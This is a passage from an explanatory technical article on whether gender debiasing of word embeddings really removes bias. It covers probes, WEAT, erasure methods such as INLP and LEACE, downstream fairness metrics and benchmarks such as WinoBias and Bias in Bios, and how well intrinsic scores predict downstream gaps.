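Debiasing raised the probe's errors from about 70 words to 445 with hard debiasing, and from 54 to 139 with GN-GloVe, but most of the labels can still be recovered from the debiased vectors. GN-GloVe left less bias on the clustering test, while hard debiasing left less on the probe. Both tests used the most biased words, so accuracy on typical words would probably be lower.

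Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEATs with male and female names instead of words like "he" and "sister", which the debiasing methods handle well. Of the 16 names, only "John" appears in the word pairs that hard debiasing uses to find its gender direction.

| Test | p, hard-debiased word2vec | p, GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Maths and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
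| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

With eight words in each list, a p-value of 0.000077 corresponds to a single split. These results show that the associations remain, but not how much debiasing weakened them, because the paper gives neither effect sizes nor scores from before debiasing. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) provides both for GloVe. Removing the first principal component of the gender pairs lowered the effect size d from 1.57 to 1.56 for maths and arts, and left it at 1.69 for career and family and 1.63 for science and arts.

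Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing to fare no better, but did not test it. This method trains a second network to predict a word's gender projection from its vector, and adjusts the vectors to make the predictions fail. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, reran the tests on an embedding of 1,312 words trained on the text of *Metamorphosis*. Clustering accuracy was 88.9% after a simple version of hard debiasing and 66% after adversarial debiasing, and the neighbour correlations were 0.693 and 0.431. This is weak evidence for the method, because the corpus is a single novella and Kenna did not check whether the vectors still represented the words' meanings. Adding random noise to the vectors would also lower both figures, so these tests, like WEAT, need to be paired with a benchmark such as WordSim-353.

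### Why the neighbours barely move

Hard debiasing removes one direction out of 300, and most of the similarity between two words comes from the other 299. Suppose two words have vectors of length 1, a cosine of c, and projections a and b on the gender direction. After neutralising, their cosine is

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Occupation words in word2vec have an average absolute projection of 0.08 onto the gender direction. If two words with this projection lean towards the same gender and have a cosine similarity of 0.50, neutralising them lowers the similarity to 0.497. Even if both projections were 0.30, it would only fall to 0.45. A word's nearest neighbours therefore stay mostly the same, so a word that was mostly near female-biased words before neutralising still is afterwards.

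This is compatible with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Two words with a cosine of 0.13 and projections of 0.30 on the gender direction would lose about two thirds of their similarity when that direction is removed. Such pairs are not close neighbours to begin with, so removing it hardly changes which words are nearest to each other.

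The similarities that remain after debiasing reveal gender because the stereotyped words also differ in other ways. For example, male-biased words might average (0.3, 0.4) on two dimensions and female-biased words (−0.3, −0.4), with the first dimension as the gender direction. Removing that dimension leaves the groups averaging 0.4 and −0.4 on the second, which might distinguish sport from fashion. A classifier can tell most of the words apart using the second dimension alone.

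### What the debiasing theorem guarantees

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, which can look like a rebuttal. Their theorem concerns M, the table of co-occurrence statistics that skip-gram and GloVe compress. An embedding without error reproduces the entry M(w, x) as the dot product of the vector for w and a second vector for x, called its context vector. A word w is unbiased with respect to a list of word pairs if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) on the list, such as ("man", "woman").

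The theorem states that if the projection removes everything in w that lies in the space spanned by the differences x − y, the table reconstructed from the new vectors is unbiased for those pairs. The proof assumes that every context vector is the same multiple, λ, of the corresponding word vector. Then

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ w · (x − y)

The projection makes w perpendicular to every x − y, so the right-hand side is zero and the two entries are equal.

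The conditions matter because rescaling vectors to length 1 changes their dot products, so they no longer reproduce M. Removing only the first principal component also breaks the result, since it leaves w · (x − y) nonzero for any pair whose difference points partly in another direction. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that the first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the pair differences, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for more than 93%.

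Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem does not contradict Gonen and Goldberg. It guarantees equal entries for "man" and "woman", whereas their tests measure how close "nurse" is to "receptionist". Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that debiasing with a limited set of pairs is not the same as "erasing all vestiges of gender", and suggest that this may be why the clusters survive.

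### Removing more components

Removing more of the pair directions might bring an embedding closer to the theorem's conditions. Kresin and colleagues tried this on GloVe, word2vec and fastText, first removing the leading components cumulatively and then removing each one alone. Removing the first component reduced direct bias, the average size of neutral words' projections on the gender direction, almost to zero. WEAT scores changed more slowly, rising and falling as more components were removed, and the pattern differed between embeddings. Removing any single component had little effect on WEAT. Words kept fewer of their original neighbours as more components were removed.

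Direct bias collapses almost by definition when the first component is removed, because that component is the standard estimate of the gender direction. Each removal also inevitably moves the vectors further from their original positions, which the study counts as growing distortion. The loss of neighbours is better evidence of damage to meaning.

Kresin and colleagues conclude that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. This conclusion fits Gonen and Goldberg's results, but the irregular WEAT curves in the Kresin study don't establish it. The study plots normalised scores without intervals, so the swings could be small. It also doesn't compare them with the effect of removing random directions, which can change a WEAT score too.

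### Stereotypes that survive balanced text

George, Chew and Needell (2023) argue in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that stereotyped words would still be associated with each other after training on an unbiased corpus, which may be the most that debiasing can achieve. Suppose writers use both "handsome" and "engineer" mostly for men. The two words will then occur together more often than "sentimental" and "engineer", even if nobody thinks engineers are more handsome than sentimental. Replacing half of the instances of "he" with "she" does not change how often these words occur together.

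They tested the argument with counterfactual data substitution, which swaps gendered words in the training text. They also tested their own method, BIRM, which adjusts the co-occurrence counts of word pairs to what they would be if one of the words had no gender association. They trained ten GloVe embeddings for each method and ran WEATs with two kinds of attribute words. One kind was explicitly gendered words. The other was stereotyped adjectives, such as "tough" and "forceful" for men and "sympathetic" and "emotional" for women. The medians of d were:

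| Target words | Attribute words | GloVe | Substitution | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, arts | Gendered words | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| Science, arts | Gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Maths, arts | Adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science, arts | Adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Professions | Adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

Substitution overcorrected on the tests that use gendered words, so science and maths leaned female relative to the arts, but it hardly changed the results of the tests that use adjectives. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed the results in the lower three rows.

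It is less clear that those rows measure gender stereotypes. "Sentimental" and "emotional" are natural words for poetry and drama, whoever writes them, and "sympathetic" is a natural word for a therapist. An embedding without gender bias might still have a high d on these tests.

### Ordinary gender information

The same objection applies to Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The most female-biased words in their hard-debiased vocabulary include "petite", "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". The filter for gendered words had missed these. An embedding that placed "breastfeeding" no closer to women's topics than to men's would represent English less accurately. Contextual embeddings contain a similar mixture. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) lists "lipstick" and "skirts" as well as "pretty" and "looks" among its examples of female-biased words in BERT.

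K-means may also be partly separating sport from other subjects. Gonen and Goldberg's examples of male-biased words include "rookie", "training_camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee_surgery", most of which come from sports news. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Null It Out* that "chemist" may count as male-biased only because it is close to other scientific professions that were originally male-biased, and it ought to be close to them.

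George and colleagues point out that a word's legitimate meaning partly predicts its stereotype, so 50% is not necessarily the right target for clustering accuracy. Nobody knows how widely stereotyped words should be dispersed in a fair embedding.

Words that are gendered in their ordinary meaning, like "bra", probably don't explain all of the 92.5%, though how much they explain is unknown. The neighbour correlation for professions was still 0.606 after hard debiasing, and professions are not gendered by definition. An evaluator can get a better estimate by asking several people to mark which of the 1,000 words are gendered in their ordinary meaning, then rerunning the tests without those words. Restricting the test to a single field, such as occupations in medicine, would reduce the influence of topic.

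Invented words avoid the problem because they have no legitimate meaning that could be mistaken for a stereotype. George and colleagues added 32,000 sentences such as "he is an [adjective] [noun]" to three million real ones, using 20 invented adjectives and 20 invented nouns. Half the adjectives and half the nouns were stereotypically feminine, occurring three times as often with "she" as with "he", and the rest were the reverse. In ordinary GloVe vectors, the median d between the invented adjectives and nouns was 1.998. BIRM lowered it to 1.41, and lowered the d between the adjectives and explicitly gendered words from 1.997 to 0.91. The remaining link certainly comes from the stereotype, though the experiment makes the stereotype far stronger than it is in ordinary text.

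Gender information that can be recovered from debiased vectors is not harmful in itself. Gonen and Goldberg's tests show that a CV classifier could still learn to favour men from these vectors, but not that a particular classifier will.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Hard debiasing relies on people to choose the gender pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues instead let a classifier find the directions that reveal gender, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They applied it to GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words:

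1. Label 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words according to their projection on the he–she direction.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so its boundary is flat.
3. Remove from every vector the part that lies along the classifier's weights. The remaining vectors are in the classifier's nullspace, where its weighted sum is always zero.
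4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat until none can do better than guessing.

Each round always disables the classifier it has just trained, but another linear classifier may still succeed, so the method repeats. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could tell male-biased from female-biased words, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Learning the directions helped, since a linear probe scored 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from gendered pairs.

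The results on Gonen and Goldberg's tests were mixed. The V-measure, which is 100% when the clusters match the gender labels and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 100% to 0.31%. WEATs with names were no longer significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). But the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. This is probably because k-means splits the words into two large clusters, while the neighbour correlation depends only on the words closest to each profession. Male-biased and female-biased words may still form many small groups, such as engineering terms or cookery terms, without separating into two large ones.

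The fall in WEAT also needs a closer look. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared INLP with mean projection, which removes a single direction, the difference between the average male-biased and average female-biased vector. That one step lowered a linear probe to 50.6%, a level that INLP took 14 rounds to reach. Their WEAT scores with names, which appear to be test statistics rather than values of d, were:

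| Test | INLP, 1 round | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.278 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| Maths and arts | 0.347 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| Science and arts | 0.203 | −0.310 | 0.110 |

INLP looks better on the first two tests, though its scores did not fall steadily. They matched those of mean projection after two to four rounds, rose again, and then dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25, when linear probes could no longer detect any gender information to remove. On the third test, the association reversed.

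To test the effect of INLP's later rounds, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 random projections, and repeated this 500 times. On average, the career and family score matched INLP's, the maths score was slightly higher, and the science score was close to zero. Random projections without mean projection slightly raised WEAT scores in most cases. So one step that targets gender is necessary, but after it, removing random directions lowers WEAT scores about as much as removing supposedly gendered ones. The lower scores from INLP's later rounds are therefore poor evidence that those rounds removed more bias.

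In the same experiment, INLP raised the correlation with human similarity judgements on SimLex-999 from 0.373 to 0.489, but 35 random projections alone raised it to 0.447, which accounts for most of the apparent gain in quality. INLP also disturbed the vocabulary more than mean projection did. It changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while mean projection changed eight.

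### LEACE and the limits of a linear guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equivalently, every coordinate must have zero covariance with the label. "Better" here means a lower average loss under any convex loss function, including those used to train logistic regression and linear support vector machines. A linear probe's average loss can't be lower than it would be if each word's vector were replaced by its class average. If the class averages are equal, that replacement gives every word the same vector, so the probe can only make a constant guess.

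The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets this condition while moving the vectors as little as possible on average. Its formula is

new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The method first subtracts the mean vector μ and whitens the result with the matrix W, which makes the variance equal in all directions. P then picks out the part that covaries with the gender label, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the method subtracts the result from the original vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction in the whitened space when the label has two values. The method doesn't require training classifiers or repeating the procedure. Its guarantee is exact for the words used to compute the averages and approximate for new ones.

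Mean projection satisfies the same condition, so it gives the same linear guarantee, though it may move the vectors further than necessary. A third method, R-LACE, reaches a similar result by setting a classifier against a projection: one learns to predict gender while the other learns to prevent it. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, removing one direction with R-LACE brought a linear probe on GloVe down to almost 50%. The paper also ran WEATs with names after each method had removed a single direction:

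| Direction removed | d, career and family | d, maths and arts | d, science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| First principal component of gender pairs | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| First INLP direction | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| R-LACE direction | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

After R-LACE, the p-values were between 0.062 and 0.073. The effect size d was still about 0.8, which is considerable for an embedding in which linear probes detect almost no gender information. These results are compatible because linear erasure equalises the male and female averages over thousands of labelled words, but a WEAT uses only eight male and eight female names, whose averages can still differ.

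"No better than a constant guess" also does not rule out accurate classification by a simple threshold. Imagine that after erasure, all female-biased words are at 0 on some axis, three quarters of the male-biased words are at 1, and the rest are at −3. Both groups average 0, so the condition holds and training a logistic regression would produce only a constant guess. But with groups of equal size, the rule "male if above 0.5" would classify 87.5% of the words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can also rank one group above the other more often than not, even when their averages are equal. In this example, a random male-biased word outranks a random female-biased one 75% of the time.

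The guarantee also applies to the data as a whole, not to each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be undetectable across a set of biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. This may help explain a result in *LEACE*, which tested a classifier that predicts people's occupations from BERT vectors of their biographies. The classifier recognised men's and women's occupations at different rates, and erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap again to 0.158.

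### What nonlinear probes recover

In the example with words at −3, 0 and 1, a probe that can draw two boundaries would classify every word correctly. Nonlinear probes can also often recover gender from real embeddings after debiasing. A small neural network recovered gender from GloVe with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after mean projection. After R-LACE, both a neural network and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel exceeded 90% accuracy.

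Results depend heavily on the type of probe. After INLP, an RBF support vector machine, the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance, but the neural network still reached 85.0% accuracy. An evaluator who ran only the support vector machine would have reported complete removal. A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier could not detect gender with the data it had, so a claim of removal should be tested with several kinds. Accuracy is a coarse measure, and a compression probe also captures how hard the information is to extract.

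Some methods aim to defeat nonlinear probes too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which searches for a projection after which male-biased, female-biased and neutral words have the same distribution, not just the same average. The version that worked best on GloVe applies LEACE first. They compared it with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which transform the vectors with neural networks:

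| Embedding | Nonlinear probe, accuracy | Neighbours kept | Correlation on WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, 125 dimensions | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The third column compares the nearest half of the vocabulary before and after debiasing, so chance would give 0.50. All three methods reduce the probe to near-chance accuracy, but they change the neighbours considerably and lower the agreement with human judgements. Some of this damage may be unavoidable. The labels come from projections on the gender direction, so the labelled words can include ones like "bra", and an eraser that hides their gender also removes some of their meaning.

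*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in effectively encrypted form. Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for vectors that go straight into a linear classifier, and warned in 2020 that it does not protect gender from nonlinear classifiers. Anyone who passes the vectors to a neural network with several layers has to test that network itself for bias.

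## Measuring bias in the system that uses the embeddings

To measure downstream bias, an evaluator has to decide which system to test, whom its mistakes hurt and which kind of mistake matters. A hiring classifier does harm when it overlooks qualified women. A hate speech detector can do harm by letting abuse through to its targets, or by flagging harmless posts and silencing the people who wrote them. In coreference resolution, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues consider the more harmful mistake to be a missed link, such as failing to recognise that "she" refers to a farmer or a chief executive.

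The evaluator should test the embedding on the task people will use it for. If people will use it for several tasks, each needs its own test, because the harmful mistakes differ from task to task. The tests below all measure unequal treatment, not harmful portrayal.

### Precision, recall and F1 gaps

Most downstream measures compare a system's performance on two groups. For a hate speech detector, recall is the share of hateful tweets that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful. F1 combines the two:

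F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector gives these invented results on tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women:

| | Aimed at men | Aimed at women | Gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets caught | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 | |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 20 of 400 | 50 of 400 | |
| Precision | 60/80 = 0.75 | 75/125 = 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
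| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The detector has higher recall on tweets aimed at women than on tweets aimed at men, so it misses less of the abuse women receive. But its precision is lower for women, since 40% of the tweets it flags are harmless, compared with 25% for men. The F1 scores are equal, so an evaluator who reported only F1 would miss both differences.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, explain why F1 can fail to reveal bias in practice. A detector that associates a group with hatefulness will flag more of that group's tweets, both hateful and harmless. Recall rises and precision falls, so F1 stays relatively stable. Evaluators should therefore report precision and recall separately for hate speech detection.

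### Fairness criteria

Several fairness criteria require one or more of these gaps to be zero. The example fails all of the common ones:

| Criterion | What must be equal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | Recall | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Equalised odds | Recall and false positive rate (the share of harmless tweets flagged) | 0.60 and 0.05 | 0.75 and 0.125 |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |
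| Demographic parity | Share of all tweets flagged | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the first two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They considered outcomes that people want, such as a loan, and argued that among people who would repay it, the same share of each group should get one. They rejected demographic parity because a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Under demographic parity, a perfect hate speech detector would also be unfair if one group received more abuse.

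*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses broader versions that compare whole probability distributions. Independence corresponds to demographic parity and separation to equalised odds. Sufficiency measures whether a given prediction is equally likely to be right for each group, so it is related to predictive parity.

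A system usually cannot meet all of these criteria. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the reason from the definitions:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Here p is the share of tweets aimed at a group that are hateful. Suppose precision is 0.75 and recall 0.60 for both groups, but 20% of the tweets aimed at men are hateful and 50% of those aimed at women. The false positive rate is then 0.05 for men and 0.20 for women. Predictive parity and equalised odds therefore conflict whenever p differs between groups, unless the system makes no mistakes. Precision and recall can still both be equal across groups, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but the false positive rates must then differ.

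The evaluator should therefore choose a criterion based on the harm, before seeing any results. It also helps to check which quantity a paper computed, because the names vary. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use "predictive parity" for equal precision in their main text, but their appendix gives the formula for equal false positive rates under that name.

### WinoBias

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, which tests whether systems rely on stereotypes when they link pronouns to occupations. It has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. One pair consists of "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she" in place of "he". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. The bias score is the system's performance on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its performance on those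 that contradict it.

Sentences like this one, called Type 1, require knowledge of the world. Syntax also helps in Type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." The best neural system of the time had an F1 of 76.0 on stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. On Type 2, the scores were 88.7 and 75.2.

WinoBias takes its stereotypes from US employment statistics. An occupation counts as female if most of its workers are women, so "accountant" (61% women) and "editor" (52%) are female, while "salesperson" (48%) is male. Few people hold these stereotypes as firmly as the ones about nurses and carpenters, but WinoBias weights all occupations equally. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that the occupations appear in proportions far from their real frequencies, which makes WinoBias unsuitable for estimating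 performance on natural text.

The WinoBias sentences are also deliberately difficult. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the male and female words in part of OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated text, the neural system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They conclude that systems often do not rely on stereotypes when other clues are available. But this F1 covers every kind of reference, so it could hide a larger effect on pronouns that refer to occupations. Zhao and colleagues also warn that WinoBias can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias, and the same is true of WEAT.

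### Gender-labelled abusive tweets

For hate speech detection, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took an existing collection of abusive tweets and hand-labelled each tweet in the test set as targeting men, women or neither. An invented example of a hateful tweet targeting women is "she's an idiot, ignore her". They report a test set of ten thousand tweets, but Katô and Miyao count 15,000: 1,837 aimed at men, 1,594 aimed at women and 11,569 neutral.

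Before any debiasing, the direction of the precision gap depended on the embedding. With fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men, but with word2vec vectors it was 4 points lower. With both embeddings, recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

The labels record whom a tweet targets, not who wrote it. Low precision on tweets aimed at women means that the detector wrongly flags tweets about women, which men may have written. To measure whether the detector censors a group's own speech, the evaluator has to sort tweets by author or dialect. Katô and Miyao used a program that estimates dialect from a tweet's words. It classified 9,722 of the test tweets as white-sounding and 1,798 as African-American-sounding, but it can be wrong about individual authors.

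Katô and Miyao merged the original collection's "abusive" and "hateful" labels into "hate speech", and its "spam" and "normal" labels into "not hate speech", so a detector can score well by recognising insults of any kind. All the tweets date from eleven days in spring 2017, so a gap measured on them may not hold for current slang.

### Bias in Bios

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. A classifier predicts each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence. For example, if a biography begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse," the classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest, such as "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998" and a mention of patient support. The gender gap for each occupation is the classifier's recall for women minus its recall for men.

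One of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those it recognised. A recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried three ways of representing a biography: a list of the words it contains, the average of their fastText vectors, and a recurrent neural network. The average is the most convenient for testing a debiased embedding, because it only requires replacing the vectors and retraining a simple classifier. That classifier was also the most sensitive to gendered words. Removing first names and swapping words like "he" and "she" changed 12.2% of its predictions, compared with 5.5% for the word list and 4.6% for the neural network. This swap is a useful second test because the rest of the biography stays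 the same.

With 28 occupations, the evaluator also needs to summarise the gaps. Orgad and colleagues add up the absolute gaps, and they also correlate the gap in each occupation with its percentage of women to show whether the system disadvantages whichever gender is in the minority. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it can be close to 1 even if every gap is tiny. The sum does, but random errors enlarge it. If an occupation had 50 men and 50 women in the test set and a true recall of 0.80 for both, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 6 points.

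De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and acknowledge that treating it as binary leaves some people out. A gap also doesn't necessarily show that a classifier relies on stereotypes. When they removed names and pronouns, the correlation between the gaps and the percentage of women in each occupation fell only from 0.86 to 0.71 for the fastText classifier. The neural network evidently used other gendered words, such as "women" and "husband", but the gaps may also arise because men and women in the same occupation have different specialisms. Hardt and colleagues proved that no measure based only on predictions, correct answers and group membership can always tell such explanations apart.

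### Bias from the classifier and its training data

A gap in the finished system does not always come from the embedding. In the WinoBias experiments, a rule-based system that used no word embeddings had the largest gap. Its F1 on Type 1 sentences was 39.2 points higher when they fitted the stereotype than when they contradicted it. In *Bias in Bios*, the bag-of-words classifier also used no pretrained vectors, yet its gaps correlated at 0.85 with the percentage of women in each occupation, almost the same as for the classifier that used fastText.

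Training data are an obvious source of bias. Over 80% of the people and characters that OntoNotes refers to with "he" or "she" are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of the training data and the embeddings separately in the neural system, after replacing names with neutral codes. Hard-debiased embeddings reduced the gap on Type 1 sentences from more than 21 points to 7.9. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text, while keeping the ordinary embeddings, reduced it to 5.9. Doing both reduced it to 1.1.

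Orgad and colleagues froze the language model RoBERTa, so the gender information in its vectors stayed the same, and trained only a simple occupation classifier on its output. When they removed biographies from the training data until every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the sum of the recall gaps fell from 3.09 to 1.62, or from about 11 points per occupation to 6. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%.

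To attribute a change in bias to debiasing, the evaluator has to replace only the embedding and keep the classifier, its training data and its settings the same. The evaluator should freeze the vectors while the classifier trains, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did, because training could otherwise put the stereotype back. Training a version with random vectors also helps. If its gap between groups is nearly as large as the original system's, debiasing the embedding could not have achieved much.

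### Telling a gap from noise

A test set is a sample, so part of any gap is due to chance. For recall, the standard error of the gap is

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two recalls and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of hateful tweets. In the worked example this is 0.065, so the 95% confidence interval for the recall gap of −0.15 runs from about −0.28 to −0.02. With half as many tweets it would include zero.

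Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, argues that the usual test sets are too small for all but the most extreme biases. For two groups of equal size and 95% confidence, the paper's formula for the number of examples needed comes to

n > 3.69 × (2σ² + 4δ/3) / δ²

where δ is the difference in accuracy and σ² is the variance of each example's contribution to it. With δ = 0.05, Ethayarajh obtains 11,903 sentences, almost four times the size of WinoBias, which would be large enough only for gaps of 9.75 points or more.

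Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to this method because they find confidence intervals confusing to interpret. A more serious problem is that Ethayarajh sets σ² to its maximum of 4. Since σ² is roughly four times the error rate, this assumes the system gets every sentence wrong. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, the same formula gives a required sample of about 2,500 sentences, fewer than WinoBias contains.

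The sentences in WinoBias are not independent, however, because they share 40 occupations. An evaluator who wants to know whether a gap would hold for other occupations should resample whole occupations instead of single sentences. This will usually give a wider confidence interval.

Training also adds noise, since a classifier that starts from different random values ends up with a different gap. Orgad and colleagues trained the same coreference system ten times. Its F1 on OntoNotes hardly varied (76.4, with a standard deviation of 0.17), but its WinoBias gap averaged 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0. With that much variation, the gaps from two runs of an unchanged system would differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty. A developer who compared one run before debiasing with one run after could mistake such a difference for progress.

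Averaging ten runs of each version would reduce that margin to about 0.9 points. If the debiasing method retrains the embedding, the runs should include newly trained embeddings as well as newly trained classifiers. Zhao and colleagues ran each system only once on the WinoBias test set, so small differences between their results mean little.

### How far to trust a downstream score

Even a gap that stays the same over many runs may not measure the intended harm. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists pitfalls in fairness benchmarks that cast doubt on whether they measure the stereotyping their users think they measure. The female "accountant" in WinoBias and the merging of insults with hate speech in the tweets raise the same doubt.

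If a debiasing method lowers the WEAT score but not the WinoBias gap, the flaw could be in WinoBias as well as in WEAT. The downstream score is still better evidence about a particular system because it counts the system's actual mistakes. An evaluator should read a sample of those mistakes to see whether they involve a stereotype, and repeat the test on text from the product's own users where possible.

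Noise in the downstream score also limits how well any other measure can predict it. If half the variance in the measured gaps is noise, even a perfect measure of the true gaps would correlate with the measured gaps at only about 0.71. A weak correlation between WEAT and a downstream score can therefore result from a noisy downstream test.

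## Testing whether WEAT predicts downstream bias

A developer who reports only a WEAT score assumes that systems built on lower-scoring embeddings treat groups more equally. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues designed an experiment to test this assumption:

1. Train an embedding and compute its WEAT effect size.
2. Train a system on the embedding, keeping the vectors frozen, and measure the system's performance gap.
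3. Alter the embedding to weaken or strengthen the stereotype, and take both measurements again.
4. After many alterations, compute the correlation between the effect sizes and the gaps.

The researchers altered the embeddings by rebalancing the training text and by running Attract-Repel, using each method both to increase and to decrease bias. Both methods need lists of stereotyped words. To build these, the researchers merged the words of WEAT tests 6, 7 and 8, added each word's 100 nearest neighbours from a separate embedding, and removed odd terms by hand, which left 200 to 400 words. Because the altered words include the ones WEAT measures, the score should respond easily. Altering only the exact WEAT words gave similar but weaker trends.

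They left out hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these methods hardly change a word's neighbours, so the team expected them to lower WEAT scores without changing downstream bias. Leaving them out favoured WEAT, because they were the methods most likely to weaken its correlation with downstream bias. But the expectation was doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues had already found that hard debiasing roughly halved a coreference system's gap.

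### Results by task, language and embedding

The experiment covered coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish, with word2vec and fastText embeddings. For coreference, the team trained the embeddings on about 440 million words of Wikipedia, and for hate speech on 38 million words of English tweets and 143 million words of Spanish ones. Combining each WEAT test with each embedding and with gaps in precision and recall gave 32 scatterplots:

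| Task | Embedding | Correlation with precision gap | Correlation with recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English | word2vec | moderate positive | moderate positive |
| Coreference, English | fastText | none | none |
| Hate speech and gender, English | both | none | none overall, but opposite signs for the two altering methods |
| Hate speech and gender, Spanish | word2vec | none | none |
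| Hate speech and gender, Spanish | fastText | moderate negative | none |
| Hate speech and migrants, Spanish | word2vec | negative in some conditions | none |
| Hate speech and migrants, Spanish | fastText | none | positive with text balancing only |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggested that fastText behaves less predictably because it builds word vectors from shared strings of characters. Altering one word's vector also affects other words that contain the same strings.

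In English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT and the recall gap was moderately positive for Attract-Repel and moderately negative for text balancing. Pooling the two methods hid both correlations. A reader therefore cannot tell from a drop in WEAT whether the recall gap grew or shrank without knowing which method lowered the score.

Even the positive correlation does not mean debiasing made the detector fairer. The recall gap (men minus women) started at −6 points, so a gap that falls along with WEAT moves further from zero.

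The Spanish results are weaker evidence. The team had only one WEAT for each type of bias and fewer embeddings, many with similar scores. It thought the positive result for migrants was probably noise. The detectors also recognised hate speech against women more easily than other hate speech, so there was no disadvantage to women for debiasing to remove.

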